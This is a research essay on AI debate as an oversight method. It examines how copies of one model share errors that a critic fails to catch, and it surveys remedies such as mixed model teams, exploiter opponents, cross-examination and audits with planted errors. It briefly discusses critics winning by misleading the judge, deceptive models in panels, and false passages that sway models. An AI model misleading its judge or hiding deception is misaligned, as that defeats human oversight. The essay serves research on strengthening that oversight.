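The Go case shows that opposing rewards and a perfect judge are not enough to expose a shared error, even when the error is not hard to find. A network with about one-fiftieth as many parameters as KataGo found the flaw, which is one reason to consider training separate opponents for debaters.

However, a critic in a debate is rewarded for finding fault with a finished answer, so it encounters a shared error every time the proposer makes one. KataGo's copies never had this task. Each chose where to play and could ignore a ring of stones for the whole game. The nearest equivalent in Go is to start training games from positions that contain rings, and this did teach KataGo to handle the rings it practised on. A copy might well have succeeded if it had been told to attack a particular ring, because the moves are simple.

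A critic still has to choose what to check, and if it rates the faulty step as safe, it may check other steps instead, much as KataGo played elsewhere on the board.

Language models can also reason in words. A model that misjudges a ring at first glance could list its liberties one by one and notice that it had counted some of them twice. KataGo can only search further, and its search relies on estimates from the same network that misjudges rings. A language model has also learned from human writing, which may explain why the model's quick answer is wrong, while KataGo had no such explanations. These differences give a critic more ways to notice a shared error, but they help less if its written reasoning repeats the mistake or if the model learned the mistake from human writing.

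The attacker's win rates measure how reliably an opponent can exploit the weakness on purpose, not how often KataGo misjudges an ordinary game. Likewise, most questions put to a debating model do not come from someone looking for its blind spots. But debate training can make a rare shared error more common by rewarding it, whereas KataGo's self-play gave neither copy a reason to seek out rings.

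## Ways to make the debaters' errors differ

The program that beat KataGo had its own weights and was trained only to beat KataGo. A developer could train a similar opponent for a debater, or keep two copies of one model and vary their prompts, activations or access to information. Most of these remedies aim to raise the detection rate. Researchers have tested many of them only in consensus discussion, where conformity causes many of the failures. Remedies that only reduce conformity may do little for debate, because a critic that wins by objecting is already rewarded for disagreeing. Debate is more likely to benefit from remedies that help a copy find the right answer.

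### Different prompts

The cheapest change is to give each copy a different prompt. Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, tried this on games such as Nim, in which two players take turns removing objects and mathematics settles the best move. They first modelled what happens when two copies with the same prompt discuss a move. If the copies choose the same move, they keep it. If they disagree, a move wins with a probability equal to the model's initial preference for it. If that preference is *p*₀, and *p*ₜ is the move's probability after *t* rounds, then

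*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ² + 2*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)*p*₀

An answer that starts at 10%, like "eight" in the prime example, falls to 2.8% after one round, and one that starts at 90% rises to 97.2%. The formula closely matched how several models behaved in one of the games.

In the first step of the remedy, the model restates the rules and works out a general strategy. In the second, each copy writes itself a prompt that takes a different approach to the problem. The first step alone raised GPT-4o mini's average share of best moves across four games from 40% to 57%, but did not help a small Qwen model. When all copies had the first step, those with different prompts won more games than those with identical ones. The benefit mostly disappeared on commonsense questions, where GPT-4o scored 83.9% with the full method and 84.3% with ordinary discussion.

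Prompts therefore seem to help most when a model knows a method but fails to use it. A critic could benefit from planning its own solution before it reads the proposer's. A new prompt is less likely to correct a false belief. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a panel of copies judged whether evidence supported a set of claims. Copies with different personas still made correlated errors, and rewriting the prompts left many of those errors in place. Varying the prompts adds only a little text, but some of the prompts in *Critical or Compliant?* that led models to find more flaws also led them to raise more false objections.

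### Steering the model's activations

MoLaCE, short for Mixture of Latent Concept Experts, changes a model's activations instead of its prompt. It targets errors that come from the wording of a question. A model asked which health risks scientists have proved MSG to cause may list some, even though it would call MSG safe if the question were neutral. As *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* describes it, the method works as follows:

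1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in their stance, such as asking for evidence that supports a claim or evidence that challenges it.
2. They record the activations in a middle layer for both prompts and average the differences over several pairs. The result is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds roughly to stance.
3. They add this direction to the activations at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, which gives seven variants of the model.
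4. For each new word, they average the variants' predictions, with more weight on the variants that suit the prompt.

In one test, a Llama model answered about 35% of questions correctly without steering, and at least one steered variant was right for about 70% of all the questions. Part of that increase comes from having several attempts, but the same weights could still produce many right answers that the unsteered model did not give.

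On neutrally worded questions about common misconceptions, MoLaCE raised accuracy from 64% to 74% for a Mistral model and from 49% to 51% for Llama. Discussion between four unsteered Llama copies lowered accuracy to 33%, while discussion between steered copies raised it to 60%.

However, all the copies in those discussions used the same mixture of variants, so steering did not make them differ. A developer could instead steer only the critic towards challenging the answer, which might raise the detection rate or might just produce a critic that objects to every answer. The researchers mention giving each copy its own steering but did not test it. Steering also requires access to the model's activations and extra computation for each word.

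### Training a model on its own disagreements

A developer can also train a model to handle conflicting answers better. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem. They then showed it one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and had it weigh the two and write new solutions. Training rewarded solutions in both rounds for being correct, not for beating another copy.

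One experiment compared training on disagreements with ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. Five copies of each trained model answered questions from four mathematics benchmarks, took a majority vote, discussed the questions for one round and voted again. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 54.2% before discussion and 53.6% after it. Training on disagreements gave 56.7% before and 61.6% after. The gains were smaller for models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

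Liu and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model in which discussion alone does not change a copy's average belief in the right answer. The belief rises only if the copy's own assessment of the arguments favours the right answer more than its current belief does. With each round, the gains shrink and the copies' answers become more alike.

This training could make a critic better at finding flaws that it sometimes notices, but it cannot do much about an error that the model makes every time, because it skips problems on which all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight attempts include a right answer only about 8% of the time. The method also requires the correct answer to each problem and, for the two larger models, twice as many solutions per problem.

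### Mixed teams of models

A critic from another model family has different weights and at least partly different training data, so it may have information the proposer lacks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that strong reasoning models gained most from unrelated checkers. Most other evidence on mixing models comes from consensus discussion. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a mix of models is the most consistently reported reason for gains from such discussion.

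*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, June 2026) compared teams of identical models with mixed teams on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The identical models were copies of GPT-4o mini, given either the same prompt or prompts for different styles of reasoning. The mixed teams combined GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus.

| Method | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
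|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 43.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 61.5% |
| Copies, same prompt | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 54.0% |
| Copies, different prompts | 59.0% | 95.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| Mixed team, vote only | 50.5% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Mixed team, discussion | 63.5% | 89.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |

Different prompts had a large effect on school mathematics but none on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or on its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Mixed teams did much better on both. Niu and Zhang conclude that copies share knowledge gaps that prompts cannot fill. That may be true, but the comparison does not establish it, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus are probably stronger than GPT-4o mini. A team of three DeepSeek-V3 copies might have done as well as the mixed team. With 200 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

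The full ARMOR-MAD system skips discussion when at least two of its three models give the same first answer, which raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. When it skipped discussion, its answer was right 91–99% of the time. Agreement between different models was therefore a good sign that the answer was correct, but skipping discussion also removed a chance to correct the remaining errors. On competition mathematics, where the models often disagreed at first, skipping reduced the amount of text by about a tenth.

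Studies that compare mixed teams with the best team of copies give less encouraging results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best teams of copies. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested mixed teams with five copies each of two models, and in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than a team of copies of the better model. Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, while Qwen copies scored 58.8% and Llama copies 39.3%. But Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0% on the same questions, far above what either scored with its own copies, so a developer would have to test each pairing.

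Models from different families can also lose their differences by conforming to one another. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), discussion among five models from different families raised the quality of their creative writing but made the results less varied than separate answers followed by a vote. Giving debaters opposing rewards would remove some of the pressure to conform. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied panels that contained a malicious model from the same family as the honest members. Replacing one honest member with an honest model from another family improved the panel in every setting tested. This supports using a model from another family against deliberate deception, though not necessarily against an honest mistake that the models share.

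### Whether models fall for their own family's arguments

If copies are especially poor critics of one another, a model might be easier to mislead with text it wrote itself. Becker, Wahle and colleagues tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (June 2026) and found almost no such effect. Three open models each wrote false passages supporting wrong answers to a set of questions, then answered the questions after reading their own passages or another model's. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions of moral judgement.

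| Model answering | Passages by Llama-3.3 | Passages by GLM-4.7 | Passages by GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 32.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 31.7 | 45.9 | 41.2 |

No model lost the most accuracy from its own passages. Llama's passages were the least harmful to every reader, and Llama was usually the hardest model to mislead. The only sign of a same-model effect was that Llama's advantage over the other readers was smaller on passages it had written. Rephrasing those passages made no difference, so Llama's preference for its own wording did not explain the effect.

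The experiment is evidence against the idea that a critic is easily swayed just because the proposer's writing style matches its own. It provides less evidence about shared errors, because the models wrote falsehoods when instructed to and did not necessarily believe them. The readers also worked alone, with no reward for finding flaws, and Becker and colleagues did not test mixed teams.

### Separate weights and earlier versions

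A developer with only one model family can train the proposer and critic as two separate sets of weights. Kenton and colleagues suggest that sharing weights may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, and that separating them would double the memory needed. Separation would let the critic keep skills that training as the proposer might weaken. But both sets of weights would start from the same pretrained model, so an error learned in pretraining would probably remain in both until training on a reward changed it in one of them.

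Playing against saved versions of the model mainly prevents forgetting, since a saved critic may still be able to refute errors that the current one no longer encounters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes SPPO, a language-model training method in which a model improves by playing against its previous version. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycles in their debate training, so there may have been little forgetting for saved opponents to prevent. Saved opponents also require storage and extra debates, and an error present since pretraining would appear in every saved version.

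### Opponents trained to exploit

The best-known way to address the blind spots of self-play is the league that DeepMind built in 2019 for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The main agents played against themselves and against past versions of other agents in the league. Other agents, called main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter did not have to play well in general, so it could repeat any unusual attack that worked until a main agent learned to defend against it. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to a model trained on human games so that they would look for new weaknesses. AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players, but DeepMind had to train a dozen agents at once.

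In debate, a developer could freeze the proposer, train a separate critic only to defeat it, and then train the proposer against that critic. The critic could search for one recurring error instead of solving problems and judging solutions of every kind. The attackers in the Go experiments worked similarly, but after nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo was still vulnerable to new versions of the attack.

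The rules of StarCraft and Go decide the winner, so an exploiter can win only by beating its opponent. In debate, a judge decides, so a critic can also win by misleading the judge, which may be much easier than finding a flaw that the proposer's own copies miss. A league of exploiters could therefore end up finding weaknesses in the judge rather than in the proposer. That would be useful for testing a judge but a poor way to train a proposer, unless the judge could reliably reject false objections.

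### Running code and retrieving documents

Two copies that believe the same falsehood may still change their minds if they see evidence from outside their weights, and the clearest example is the result of running code. In the problem about the walker on a tree, the critic correctly said that Sonnet's formula failed but gave the true value as 4 instead of 5. A short simulation would have produced a value close to 5. The judge could run it too, so code can help both to find a flaw and to prove it. Running a correct program could also stop a critic from inventing failures in it.

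Running code helps only with claims that a program can test, and someone still has to choose the test. A critic that misunderstands a problem in the same way as the proposer may write a test with the same wrong expected result. Developers also need a secure place to run model-written programs.

Retrieved documents can supply facts that neither copy knows. Becker and colleagues tested the effect of giving a passage to only some of three copies. On one set of commonsense questions, giving a true passage to one copy produced 48–81% of the benefit of giving it to all three. A false passage given to one copy did 25–28% of the harm it did when all three received it. The copies in these tests were trying to reach consensus, but in a debate, the critic could show the passage directly to the judge.

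False documents are the main risk. A relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12–43 percentage points. When all three copies read the passage and then voted, adding a sentence that warned it might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding another copy to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, and lowered it by 7 or 8 points for two models on moral questions. This may be because the extra copy contributed only after the others had given their solutions.

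If both debaters search with similar queries, they may retrieve the same misleading page. Having them search separately, or requiring the critic to look for evidence against the answer, would make their information differ more.

### Questioning earlier copies and inspecting internals

Cross-examination, the rule that lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, can also expose a sincere error that conflicts with the model's other beliefs. Suppose a proposer works through a complicated machine design and concludes that the machine would produce unlimited energy, and the critic cannot find the faulty step. The critic can still ask a saved copy of the proposer, without showing it the design, whether any machine can produce more energy than it receives, and then show the judge that the copy answered "no".

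The judge then knows that something is wrong, though not where. But if the model consistently believed the false claim, every saved copy would support it. A debater could also exploit the rule by asking questions so obscure that even an honest opponent would answer them inconsistently. The main extra work is saving each debater's state and running the additional questions, since the judge needs to read only the answers a debater chooses to show.

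*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of debate that combines cross-examination with tools for inspecting a model's internals. Each debater could examine an earlier version of its opponent and win by showing the judge evidence of deception or dangerous reasoning. The tools might also expose ordinary errors, for example by revealing that the proposer had guessed a formula and invented the derivation afterwards.

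Hubinger points out that the training signal would be hard to obtain. The debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, that doing so can win debates, and which bad behaviour to look for. To practise catching deception, they would need deceptive models to inspect, which the developer is trying not to create. Practising on ordinary mistakes would avoid that problem, but if both copies sincerely believe the same falsehood, the critic may inspect the proposer's internals and find nothing it considers wrong.

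### When a different opponent is worse

Several of these remedies have drawbacks because they make the debaters less alike. Without shared weights, one debater may be much stronger than the other, an imbalance Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. A weaker critic may not understand the proposer's argument. A debater also cannot predict a different model's answers as well as its own copy's, which makes it harder to hold an evasive opponent to a definite answer.

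*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) notes that mixing models with different weights in a panel does not guarantee different errors either. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, using models from two families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted.

The critic's ability matters as well as its independence. Consider 200 wrong answers, half with errors that the proposer makes only occasionally and half with errors that it shares with its copies. A copy finds 95% of the occasional errors and 5% of the shared ones. A weaker model from another family finds 45% of each. If their misses are otherwise independent, they would find these numbers:

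| Critic | Occasional errors found | Shared errors found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Weaker outside model | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Both | 97 | 48 | 145 |

Replacing the copy with the outside model would lower the total, even though the outside model finds nine times as many shared errors. Using both would be much better. But if each critic wrongly objects to 5% of correct answers, about 10% would receive at least one false objection, and the judge would have more to check.

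An outside critic might also need training, since in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a frozen outside critic worked no better than using none. Their main experiment does not show how a critic from another model family would perform if it trained alongside the proposer.

### Testing with known errors

Before relying on any of these remedies, a developer can measure how well it works on known errors. The most direct test uses the model's own mistakes. The developer finds questions that have reliable answers but that the model repeatedly gets wrong, has experts locate the flaw in each wrong solution, and measures how often a copy of the model detects each flaw.

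The results for individual errors matter more than the average. If 300 independent critiques all miss a flaw, the developer can be 95% confident that the detection rate for that flaw is below 1%. Collecting that many critiques for every error may be impractical, but a first round of 20 per error would show which errors need closer study. The same test on correct solutions would measure how often the critic raises false objections.

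A developer can also plant errors, for example by changing one step of a correct proof. The developer then knows where the flaw is and doesn't need experts to find it. But the model might never have made that mistake itself, so a copy may catch it more easily than a real shared error. The experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests giving both debaters the same false passage, which would imitate a shared error more closely. Training a false fact into the model's weights before copying it would be closer still to a shared belief, but would take more work.

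A fair test compares discussion with a majority vote among separate samples given the same mix of passages. When one of three copies had read a false passage, discussion looked robust, but it was never significantly better than the vote. The two copies that had not read the passage had outvoted the third. When all three had read it, discussion beat the vote by up to 24 percentage points but still scored 16–45 points below a single copy that had not read it. On the two sets of questions with only two possible answers, false passages that passed a check by two other models did three to seven times as much damage as those that failed, so an audit with unconvincing errors would make a critic look better than it is.

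To find out which part of the process fails, the developer can test the judge separately by giving it a correct, human-written critique of each error. If the judge rejects that critique, a better critic will not be enough. If the judge accepts it but the copy never produces a similar one, the developer needs a different prompt, a different opponent or new information. The developer should keep some of the errors out of training and repeat the test afterwards, because a critic can learn to recognise the planted mistakes without getting better at finding others.

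These tests cover only known errors. Claims that experts once accepted and later corrected may be a useful addition, especially if much of the model's training data predates the correction, because both copies could easily have learned the same mistake.
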